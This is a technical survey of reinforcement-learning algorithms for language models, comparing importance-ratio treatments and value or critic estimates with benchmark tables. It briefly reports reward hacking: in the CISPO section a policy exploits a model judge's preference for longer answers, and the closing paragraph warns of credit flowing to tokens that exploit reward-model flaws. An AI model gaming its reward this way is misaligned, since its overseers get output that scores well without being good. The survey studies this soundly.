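The product of the per-token ratios averages 1 at every length. But at 10,000 tokens, almost every completion has a weight near zero, and the average depends on a few completions with weights so large and rare that no realistic batch would include them. The estimator is therefore not useful for training, even though it is still unbiased.

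### What a token ratio leaves out

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio, which leaves the text before the token uncorrected.

Suppose a completion has two tokens. The old policy chose A or B first with equal probability, while the current policy chooses A 90% of the time. Both policies then choose C or D with equal probability. AC and BD score 1, the other two completions score 0, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of C over D after either first token. Under the current policy, C is the better second token 90% of the time, so the true gradient for this parameter is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2. Weighting the old data by only the second token's ratio, which is always 1, gives an average update of zero because A and B are equally common in that data. Multiplying by the first token's ratio as well, 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, gives the correct average of 0.2.

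Cai and colleagues show that, in general, the exact weight for a token is the product of the importance ratios for that token and all the tokens before it. This assumes the weight multiplies the true advantage under the current policy. GRPO instead uses the observed score, which also depends on how the old policy finished the text, so the exact weight for every token is the ratio for the whole completion.

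The token ratio is a good approximation when the policies are close. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that the error it causes is at most e^D − 1 times the largest possible size of the unweighted gradient, where D is the sum of |log ρ_t| over the completion. If the probability of each of 1,000 tokens has changed by 0.1%, this factor is 1.7. If each has changed by 1%, it is about 21,000. The true error is usually far smaller because increases and decreases partly cancel, but small changes per token do not guarantee a small error in a long completion.

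### GSPO, which averages the ratio over the completion

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio per completion but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product:

s_i = [ π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ]^(1/|y_i|)

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, put this into PPO's clipped objective with GRPO's advantage, and maximise the average over the group of

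min( s_i A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_i )

Before clipping takes effect, the gradient for one completion is

s_i (A_i/|y_i|) ∇log π(y_i | x)

All tokens of a completion have the same weight, so one token whose probability jumps cannot dominate the update. Once s_i passes the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, the whole completion stops contributing to the update. GRPO's length bias remains because the factor 1/|y_i| is still present.

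The geometric mean of many token ratios is usually close to 1, so the clipping limits have to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues set ε_low to 0.0003 and ε_high to 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for their GRPO baseline. A 1,000-token completion with a positive advantage reaches the upper limit when it becomes 1.49 times as likely as it was under the old policy. The threshold is 1.04 times for 100 tokens and 55 times for 10,000 tokens.

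GSPO also gives up most of the importance correction. A 1,000-token completion that has become 1.49 times as likely should have a weight of 1.49, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.0004. In effect, GSPO is a policy gradient without importance weights, except that it drops completions whose likelihood has changed too much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary test of this interpretation, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on maths problems with and without the weight s_i. Both runs used clipping, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

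Zheng and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for replacing the token ratio. The first is that the reward belongs to the whole completion, so the correction should too. This is right for the exact sequence ratio, but GSPO takes a root of that ratio, so its correction is no longer exact. The second is that a token ratio rests on a single sample from each next-token distribution and therefore cannot correct anything. This objection would apply equally to GSPO, since each completion is also a single sample, and importance sampling is unbiased even with one sample. A better objection is that token ratios don't correct for changes in the probability of earlier text, but GSPO does little to fix this. Suppose the first 500 tokens of a completion have each become 1% more likely and the next 500 have each become 1% less likely. The geometric mean of the token ratios is 0.99995, well within the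 clipping limits, although the text up to the midpoint is 145 times as likely as before.

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with checkable rewards and four updates per batch. With the same amount of compute, GSPO reached higher training rewards than GRPO and higher scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on two programming benchmarks. They report the results as curves and don't state the size of the gain. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which they interpret as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise.

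The mixture-of-experts model probably matters here. After each update, about 10% of the experts it activated for the same text were different, which made individual token ratios jump. GRPO converged only with Routing Replay, which stores the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios. GSPO worked without it because jumps at single tokens have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens.

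Cai and colleagues try to restore the correction for earlier text by giving each token the geometric mean of the ratios up to that point. Their method, TAPO, also narrows the clipping limits along the completion, in proportion to 1/√t. With checkable rewards, they report improvements over GRPO of up to 48% on maths and 12% on programming. But taking the root in the geometric mean also weakens this correction. In the two-token example it gives an average update of 0.11 instead of 0.2, and a cumulative ratio of 1.8 over 1,000 tokens becomes 1.0006. TAPO's gains may therefore come more from its clipping than from its weights.

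### CISPO, which keeps every token

Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), introduced in *MiniMax-M1*, keeps a separate ratio for each token but changes what happens at the limit. For each token it follows

min(ρ_t, c) A_i ∇log π(y_t | s_t)

averaged over all tokens in the group. The trainer computes the weight min(ρ_t, c) and then holds it fixed, so the gradient acts only on the log-probability. The general formula also has a lower limit, but MiniMax switched it off.

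MiniMax found that PPO's clipping stopped the updates for words that mark a change in reasoning, such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha". The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their importance ratios reached the clipping limit quickly. Many were clipped after the first of sixteen updates and contributed nothing to the other fifteen. DAPO's solution of raising the upper limit worked less well in MiniMax's setup.

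CISPO's cap makes the weights too small for the tokens whose probability has risen most. *MiniMax-M1* describes this as a slight bias, accepted in return for lower variance. CISPO also lacks a correction for earlier text, and the cap does not reduce the resulting error. Because CISPO never stops an update, it relies on small steps and fresh data to keep the policy from drifting. The token-level version of A-LoL had already used clipped ratios as fixed multipliers in 2023, on stored preference data.

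MiniMax tested CISPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with checkable answers. On AIME 2024, it scored higher than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. The CISPO run also used DAPO's length penalty and its filter for groups with equal rewards, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the effect of clipping better than the comparison with GRPO does. The evidence is one curve per method on a benchmark of only 30 problems.

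*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best final performance among recent algorithms. MiniMax also kept CISPO for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Lambert points out that both CISPO and GSPO come from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, which are known for numerical problems. Smaller dense models may have fewer such problems for either method to fix.

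### TOPR, which treats good and bad completions differently

Wrong weights do more damage on bad completions than on good ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains why for rewards of 1 and −1. If a trainer applies REINFORCE to old data without ratios, the update raises the log-probability of good completions and lowers that of bad ones. Log-probabilities can't rise above zero but have no lower limit, so training keeps pushing down bad completions that the policy no longer writes, and the parameters change without limit until the output degenerates. On-policy training avoids this because the policy soon stops sampling the bad completions.

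TOPR uses the ratio of the whole completion to the behaviour policy μ, but only for completions with negative rewards:

- If R ≥ 0, the update is R ∇log π(y | x).
- If R < 0, the update is min( π(y | x)/μ(y | x), 1 ) R ∇log π(y | x).

When a bad completion has become a hundredth as likely as before, its weight is 0.01, so the update lowers its probability much less. A good completion keeps its full weight even if the policy rarely generates it. With the exact ratio, its weight would be close to zero, and the policy would learn little from it.

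The next table compares the weights each method puts on ∇log π, leaving aside the size of the advantage. GRPO and CISPO weight each token separately, while TOPR applies one weight to the whole completion. The table uses ε = 0.2 for GRPO and an illustrative cap of 2 for CISPO.

| | Good, ratio 0.5 | Good, ratio 3 | Bad, ratio 0.5 | Bad, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
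| GRPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CISPO | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, with 16 sampled solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Over one pass through this fixed dataset, REINFORCE without ratios improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions no longer stated an answer in the required form. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data had passed its clipping limits. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training TOPR on only the correct solutions was stable but gave clearly lower accuracy.

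TOPR reached 75.4% on GSM8K with new samples between rounds of training. It reached 79.6% when each problem contributed only one correct solution and randomly chosen wrong ones filled the rest of the dataset. This fits the finding from the same experiments that accuracy was highest when correct solutions had 10% to 20% of the total weight. The baseline can set this share. If half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.8 changes the rewards from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −1.8, which gives the correct ones 10% of the weight.

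The evidence that the ratio needs a cap is weaker. In the default setup, the exact ratio did as well as TOPR because the trainer also limited the overall size of each gradient. The two differed only with that limit largely removed and the share of wrong solutions raised to 60%. In that setting, TOPR still improved on the starting model, while the exact ratio made it worse, raising the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

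These solutions had at most 512 tokens. In much longer completions, TOPR may learn little from its negative examples. If each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer becomes 1% less likely, the answer's weight falls to 0.00004, although the policy still makes much the same mistakes in slightly different words.

### Correcting for the sampling software

When one program samples and another trains, the full ratio for a token has two factors. The update ratio compares the current policy with the old one, both computed by the training software. The mismatch ratio,

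k_t = π_old(y_t | s_t), computed by the training software / π_old(y_t | s_t), computed by the sampling software

would be 1 if the two programs agreed. PPO's clipping applies to the update ratio. For k_t, one common remedy is truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies the token's gradient by k_t up to a fixed cap.

Zhao and colleagues introduced IcePop, which instead drops tokens on which the programs disagree badly. It multiplies the gradient by k_t if k_t lies between two limits and by zero otherwise. The Ring-1T developers set the limits to 0.5 and 5. A token with k_t = 6 thus has no influence, whereas TIS with a cap of 5 would give it five times the normal weight. Dropping the token loses any useful information it carried, but a sixfold disagreement between two copies of the same model is more likely to be a numerical error.

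*Every Step Evolves* tested IcePop on a 16.8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a base score of 63% on AIME 2025. IcePop improved the score by over 14% and finished about 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms. On Ring-1T, gradient size and the gap between the two programs both grew rapidly under plain GRPO, but IcePop kept them under control.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, made a broader comparison, with three seeds for each method. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged the accuracy over five maths benchmarks:

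| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exact k_t | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| TIS | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GSPO | 28.9 ± 1.3 | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

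IcePop clearly helped on the first model, but on the other two most of the gaps between methods were about as large as the spread between seeds. GSPO did no better than the untrained model in the first column and came second in the last. Zheng and colleagues had expected GSPO to tolerate the mismatch well enough to use the sampling software's probabilities directly, but whether it does seems to depend on the model.

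Yu and colleagues propose CIS because the same numerical disturbance changes k_t more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. If the disturbance triples the odds against a token, k_t is 2.8 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap on k_t therefore mainly affects low-probability tokens, which may be the most useful for training. CIS instead uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training software, so the cap tightens as p rises.

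Its lead over IcePop is small. In an ablation on the first model, Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights, and the average fell from 34.8 to 6.0. Almost all the variance came from ratios above 1, so raising the small weights added bias without reducing the variance much. TOPR also lets the weights of bad completions fall to zero.

### Selective Importance Sampling

In 2026, Li and colleagues introduced Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), which uses an idea from rejection sampling, a way of turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. The trainer accepts each sampled token with probability ρ_t/M_t, where ρ_t is the token's importance ratio and M_t is the largest ratio of any token in the vocabulary at that position. Accepted tokens get weight 1, and rejected tokens keep weight ρ_t.

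Li and colleagues prove that accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution and conclude that the method adds no bias. The proof is correct but the conclusion is not, because the update also includes the rejected tokens. The average weight of a token with ratio ρ_t is

(ρ_t/M_t) × 1 + (1 − ρ_t/M_t) × ρ_t = ρ_t + ρ_t(1 − ρ_t)/M_t

which is closer to 1 than ρ_t is. Take again the two completions with scores 1 and 0 and ratios 1.8 and 0.2, each now a single token, so that M_t is 1.8. The trainer always accepts the better one, so its weight is 1 instead of 1.8, and the other has an average weight of 0.29 instead of 0.2. The weighted average score is 0.5, the same as with no correction, while the true value is 0.9.

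SIS is therefore another way of trading bias for variance by pulling ratios towards 1. It takes little extra computing, about 1% per training step, because the trainer looks for the largest ratio only among the old policy's ten most likely tokens. Li and colleagues compared it with other treatments of the ratio on Qwen3-8B, with checkable rewards and four maths benchmarks:

| Treatment of the ratio | Average accuracy, % |
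|---|---|
| No ratio | 47.3 |
| Token ratio without clipping | 48.1 |
| GRPO | 49.1 |
| DAPO | 51.2 |
| GSPO | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 54.4 |
| SIS with GRPO's clipping | 52.6 |
| SIS with DAPO's clipping | 55.1 |

Li and colleagues combined SIS with three methods, and it raised the average for each, by 3.5 points for GRPO, 3.9 for DAPO and 1.1 for GSPO. The 0.7-point lead over CISPO could easily be chance, since the table doesn't report the spread between seeds. When they raised the number of updates per batch from 4 to 8 and 16, accuracy fell with and without SIS, so none of these corrections fully makes up for training on older data.

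### Ratios when the reward comes from preferences

All these comparisons used checkable rewards. MiniMax also trained M1 on open-ended requests, using a model to judge whether each answer was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. However, MiniMax compared CISPO with other methods only on maths. The Ring-1T developers used IcePop for reasoning and plain GRPO for the general training stage, but do not report a comparison for the general stage.

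The ratio's variance grows with length whatever the reward, so it affects preference training too, but chat answers and summaries are often much shorter than reasoning. In the earlier calculation with σ = 0.05, the ratio of a 100-token answer has a variance of only 0.28. A trainer who makes a few updates per batch could use this ratio without taking a root or dropping tokens. If the policy drifts further, the ratio becomes a problem even for short answers, as it did for A-LoL after thousands of updates on fixed data.

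TOPR needs more care with preference scores because it treats positive and negative rewards differently, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A baseline for each prompt would fix this, but graded scores would still be a problem. TOPR converges to a policy that produces only good completions, each in proportion to its frequency in the data times its reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, any such policy is optimal. But if a prompt has two equally common good completions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy produces the better one only two-thirds of the time.

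CISPO never drops tokens from the update, which could also be a disadvantage. If a reward model overrates some style, PPO's clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy towards it, while CISPO keeps moving the policy in that direction for as long as the trainer reuses the batch. MiniMax used CISPO without a KL penalty, and its model judge gave longer answers higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Correcting this bias before training often failed, so MiniMax monitored answer lengths during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began to exploit the bias.

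## Improved and cheaper value estimates for long completions

GRPO, GSPO and CISPO multiply their importance ratios by an advantage that is the same for every token of a completion. A critic could give each of several thousand tokens its own advantage, but PPO with its usual settings did badly on long reasoning, and most trainers stopped using a critic. Papers from 2025 attributed much of this failure to settings carried over from short completions. Four proposals from 2026 try to make the value estimate more reliable, or to get one without a second large network.

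### Why the critic failed

The final reward's weight in a token's advantage is λ^d at a distance of d tokens. At λ = 0.95, it is down to 0.006 after 100 tokens:

| λ | 100 tokens away | 1,000 tokens away | 8,192 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.99756 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.999888 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

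If the critic's training target uses the same λ, its value estimates also get worse. At λ = 0.95, the critic learns the value of an early token mostly from its own predictions over the next 20 tokens or so. Information about the final reward must then pass back through an 8,192-token completion in about 400 such stretches, each of which can add error.

Yuan and colleagues examined this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), where CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In their PPO runs, completions became shorter and accuracy fell. They attribute this to the fading reward and to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. Such a critic undervalues unfinished text, so tokens get credit just for bringing the end closer, and the policy learns to stop early.

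In *VinePPO*, also from 2025, Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the critic's predictions on partial solutions to maths problems against the true chance of success, which they estimated by having the policy finish each solution many times. PPO's critic made large errors, and it ranked alternative next steps from the same point barely better than chance. A critic can predict rewards fairly well overall by recognising hard problems and still fail at this ranking. But PPO relies on the ranking when λ is well below 1, because a step's advantage then depends mainly on how the critic's prediction changes across that step.

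VinePPO drops the critic and instead estimates the value at each reasoning step as the average reward of several new continuations from that point, nine in the main experiments. This is possible because a language model can restart from any partial text. On GSM8K and MATH, where answers can be checked, the method beat PPO and reached the same accuracy in as little as a third of the wall-clock time. However, a solution with ten steps needs 90 continuations, which together contain about as many tokens as 50 full solutions. For reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, this would take a very large amount of compute.

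### Pre-training the critic and separating its λ

Yuan and colleagues kept the critic but changed how they trained it. They first froze the policy, sampled completions from it, and trained the critic on the final rewards until its predictions were good. During the main training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's target and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The critic therefore learns from observed rewards at every position, however far it is from the end, while bootstrapping still reduces the variance of the policy's advantages.

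VAPO, which Yue and colleagues introduced later in 2025, also makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the completion:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

The final reward's weight falls by a factor of e about every 1/(1 − λ) tokens, an interval that this formula sets to 5% of the completion. For 8,192 tokens, λ is 0.99756. The first token is 20 intervals from the end, so the final reward reaches it with a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, regardless of the completion's length. VAPO therefore needs an accurate critic for early tokens, because the formula doesn't restore the reward's direct influence on them.

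The ablations fit this reading. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with checkable answers and tested it on AIME 2024:

| Configuration | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pre-training | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Leaving out critic pre-training lowered accuracy by 49 points. The 10-point lead over DAPO is harder to attribute to the critic, because VAPO also added a supervised loss on correct completions and sampled a group of 16 completions per prompt. Removing only the supervised loss reduced accuracy to 54%, and removing only the group sampling reduced it to 55%. The test was also small, with 30 problems. Still, the result shows that a critic can work on long completions, though it requires a second large network and a separate training phase before the policy starts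 to learn.

### EVPO: switching the critic off when it adds noise

Pre-training gives the critic a better start, but its predictions can get worse later, when the policy changes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, decide at every training step whether to use the critic at all. Their criterion is explained variance:

1 − Var(r − V) / Var(r)

where r is the final reward and V the critic's prediction. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they do no better than a constant. It can also be negative, in which case subtracting the predictions adds noise.

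To see where the boundary comes from, split the reward into the true value of the current state and the luck of what the policy writes next. Let S be the variance of the true values across states, L the variance due to luck, and C the variance of the critic's errors. If the errors are independent of the luck, Var(r) = S + L and Var(r − V) = C + L, so the explained variance is

(S − C) / (S + L)

Its sign depends only on whether the critic's errors are smaller than the differences between states that it is supposed to detect. With S = 0.05 and L = 0.20, which add up to the variance of a checkable reward with even odds, the possibilities are:

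| Critic's error variance C | Explained variance | Advantage variance, critic | Advantage variance, constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Even a perfect critic explains only 20% of the variance here, because the rest comes from chance and cannot be predicted. A low but positive explained variance is therefore no reason to discard a critic.

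EVPO samples a group of completions for each prompt and computes the critic's explained variance within the group. If it is positive, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline, with λ = 1. Otherwise it uses the group mean. Pan and colleagues prove that this choice never has a higher variance than the better of the two baselines, but the proof assumes exact variances, and they give no guarantee for estimates from a small group. The proof also treats the group mean as exact. With a leave-one-out mean in a group of eight completions, noise in the mean would lower the explained variance at which the two baselines have equal variance from 0 to about −0.14. In Pan and colleagues' tests, however, a threshold of 0 worked better than −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2.

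A mixture of the two baselines would be better still. Pan and colleagues switch between them instead, because the ideal weights depend on true values that nobody observes. This seems too pessimistic, since under their assumptions one can estimate the weight by regressing the observed rewards on the critic's predictions. Switching is only slightly worse in the example, though. With C = 0.02, the best mixture has a variance of 0.214, compared with 0.22 for the critic alone.

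They tested EVPO on two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake), an online shopping task and maths problems, all with automatically determined rewards. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B for maths and Qwen2.5-3B for the rest. The table gives the best validation success rate of each run:

| Method | Sokoban, % | FrozenLake, % | Shopping, % | Maths, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
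| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

The gain on Sokoban is large. On maths, the three-point lead over DAPO could be due to chance, because each figure comes from the best checkpoint and covers only 32 problems with 16 attempts each. PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks, where the outcome depends on a series of separate decisions.

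Two more experiments on the puzzles support the explanation. On Sokoban, PPO's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while the gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. Using the group mean for the first 25 to 50 steps, or pre-training the critic for 200 steps, made learning faster and steadier. Adding noise to a fully trained critic made the policy worse, and enough noise made it collapse.

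EVPO does not reduce memory use or computation, because it keeps PPO's critic in memory, trains it even when using the group mean, and samples groups as GRPO does. The test adds almost no computation because the critic's predictions are already available.

### Le Critique: information that the policy doesn't see

A critic can estimate value more easily if it is given the answer. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic either a reference solution or the other completions in the group with their rewards. The policy is not given this information. For example, a critic with the solved Sudoku grid can judge a half-filled one by comparing the two, whereas an ordinary critic must work out whether any valid solution is still possible, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle.

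Giving the critic extra information doesn't itself bias the gradient as long as that information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution fixed in advance qualifies, as do other completions sampled independently. The completion's own later tokens, its reward, and any feedback on it don't qualify, because they depend on the next token. An imperfect critic still adds bias if λ is below 1, with or without the extra information.

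The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, λ = 1 and automatically checkable tasks, with two or three seeds each:

| Task | Completions per prompt | What the critic sees | Ordinary critic against group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | correct answer | no group mean to compare |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | correct answer | better |
| CodeIO | 4 | other completions and their rewards | slightly worse |
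| Sudoku, many turns | 4 | solved grid | worse |

The informed critic produced the highest reward in all four settings and explained more of the variance than the ordinary critic. The advantage was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight. The CodeIO result may be the most widely useful because it needs no reference solution. The comparison covers rewards during training, not scores on separate benchmarks.

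The second proposal, TETHER, mixes the leave-one-out mean with an ordinary critic:

baseline = (1 − w) × leave-one-out mean + w × V(s_t)

After each batch, the trainer finds the weight w that would have best predicted that batch's rewards and averages it with earlier weights. It uses the result only for the next batch, so no completion's reward affects its own baseline. In EVPO, by contrast, the rewards that decide the switch also enter the advantages. TETHER starts at w = 0 and moves towards the critic as the critic improves.

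It did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, but was about equal to it on CodeIO and worse on Sudoku. The final weight on the critic was highest on Sudoku, although the critic alone had done worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that relying on a bad critic early in training harmed the policy, and that the harm persisted after the critic improved.

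They also found that λ matters even very close to 1. On Reasoning Gym, with up to 8,192 tokens, λ = 0.999888 led to clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 for both kinds of critic. With this value, the final reward has a weight of 40% at the first token of the longest completions, compared with practically none under VAPO's formula. Earlier comparisons that tried only 0.95 and 1, such as DeepSeek's, would have missed this improvement. A little bootstrapping may therefore help even when the critic isn't good enough for more.

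The critic started as a copy of the policy with a new output layer, so it had about 4 billion parameters, and it ran on its own GPUs. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of completions between methods but not the compute, so the group-mean method had less compute. They pre-trained the critic for only 20 steps, and more might have helped. A critic can also work with a single completion per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest completion in a group.

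### POISE: reading the value from the policy itself

The policy may already contain an estimate of its expected reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) extracts this estimate with a linear regression, called the probe. The method, POISE, takes the activations of one middle layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and adds three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. The probe predicts the expected reward for the prompt from these inputs, which total 5,123 numbers for Qwen3-4B.

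A completion's baseline can't come from a probe of its own activations. If the probe predicted a reward near 1 for a correct answer, the advantage would be near 0 and the policy would learn almost nothing from that answer. POISE therefore samples two completions of each prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's activations. The two completions are independent given the prompt, so the gradient remains unbiased. The probe is also trained to predict one completion's reward from the other's activations.

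RLOO with two completions would use the other completion's reward directly as its value estimate. If a prompt has even odds of a reward of 0 or 1, its true value is 0.5, so this estimate is always off by 0.5. The probe can learn across prompts that this kind of question has even odds.

A second argument for POISE concerns the number of prompts. If a batch has B completions, m of them for each prompt, and the baseline is fixed, the variance of the batch gradient is

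(W + m × A) / B

where W is the variance between completions of one prompt and A is the variance of the average gradient between prompts. If W were 4 and A were 1, eight completions per prompt would give 12/B and two would give 6/B. Larger groups improve the baseline, but they make the batch less varied. In a test with the baselines held fixed, Choi and colleagues found a higher estimated variance with eight completions per prompt than with one, especially when the data mixed several subjects.

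They trained two models on checkable tasks from six subjects and averaged the scores over 17 benchmarks. Every method used 512 completions per step:

| Method | Completions per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE and RLOO differ only in their baseline. POISE leads by 1.7 points on one model and 1.6 on the other, but the variation between seeds is not reported. In a separate experiment on maths alone, POISE scored 50.1 and PPO with a critic the size of the policy scored 49.3, a difference too small to favour either. Taking the baseline from the same completion reduced POISE's score to 40.7, which shows that the bias this introduces matters in practice.

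The probe adds almost no memory and no extra pass through the policy. The trainer only has to capture activations during a computation it already does and refit the regression on a buffer of recent completions. The main run kept three probes, for maths, code and everything else. Because its baseline is one number per completion, POISE improves on the RLOO baseline but does not assign credit to individual tokens, as a token-level critic is meant to do.

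### BASIS: one completion per prompt

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, sample only one completion per prompt in each training step and use the rewards of the whole batch to estimate each prompt's value. Before training, the reference policy answers every prompt many times, which gives a success rate p for each. The method then needs to know how far that rate has risen. It uses the optimal policy under a KL penalty, whose success rate follows from p alone:

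V = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

A very large β returns the original success rate, and a smaller β represents a policy that has improved further. At each step, the trainer chooses the β that makes the final baselines best fit the current batch's rewards. In the Qwen3-4B runs, β settled near 0.4. At that value, the estimated success rate is 75% for a problem that the original model solved 20% of the time, and 39% for one that it solved 5% of the time.

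BASIS then refines each estimate with a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards. This amounts to multiplying the prompt's own V by a factor that compares the other prompts' rewards with their predicted values. The factor is nearly the same for every prompt, so the differences between prompts still come from the earlier samples. If the rest of the batch did 5% better than predicted, every baseline rises by about 5%.

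The mean squared error of these values was 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++, which uses one average for the whole batch, and lower than that of a group mean of eight completions. That comparison leaves out the 64 earlier samples per prompt. For training, Gong and colleagues combined the baseline with three policy updates, GRPO's, GSPO's, and that of GPG, which has no importance ratio. The figures are average accuracies of Qwen3-4B on seven maths benchmarks:

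| Update | Eight completions, group mean | One, no baseline | One, batch mean | One, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS trained for 150 steps and the other methods for 300. With GRPO's update, it reached about the same accuracy in 8.3 hours instead of 15.5. With GSPO's update, it did worse than the plain batch mean but took about half the time. Two of the runs without a baseline collapsed, which also shows that even a crude baseline helps a lot.

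Counting the preparation reduces the saving. Before training, the reference policy generated 64 completions for each of 17,398 prompts, about 1.1 million in total, which took a few hours on the same four GPUs. The BASIS run itself used 76,800. Gong and colleagues put the overhead at well below 5% because they reused the samples in many experiments, but someone who trains a model once would lose much of the seven-hour saving. But BASIS needs no critic, and the samples fit into a small lookup table.

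### What the estimates cost

| Method | Extra network | Completions | Main additional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | critic as large as the policy | 16 per prompt | critic pre-training, two settings of λ |
| VinePPO | none | nine continuations from every reasoning step | fast generation from partial texts |
| EVPO | PPO's critic | a group per prompt | one statistic per group |
| Informed critic | critic as large as the policy | 1 to 8 per prompt in the tests | separate GPUs, preparing the hidden information |
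| TETHER | critic as large as the policy | a group per prompt | one fitted weight per batch |
| POISE | linear probes | 2 per prompt | capturing activations, a buffer |
| BASIS | none | 1 per prompt, plus 32 or 64 before training | a table of success rates |

Only VAPO, VinePPO, EVPO, the informed critic and TETHER distinguish between the tokens of a completion, and all of them except VinePPO need a large critic. POISE and BASIS need little compute because they estimate only how hard the prompt is. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, research on language models has barely explored credit assignment by bootstrapping, although it is well established elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

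### Would a preference score teach a critic as much?

Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments in which checkers supply the reward. Pan and colleagues warn that explained variance may behave differently with learned reward models, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether activations can predict graded and noisier rewards.

A reward model's scores conflict with human judgments fairly often, but it gives the same text the same score every time, so a critic can learn to predict its errors. A judge that samples its verdict, by contrast, adds noise that no critic can predict. One danger is that an accurate critic of a flawed reward model would direct credit to the tokens that exploit the flaw.

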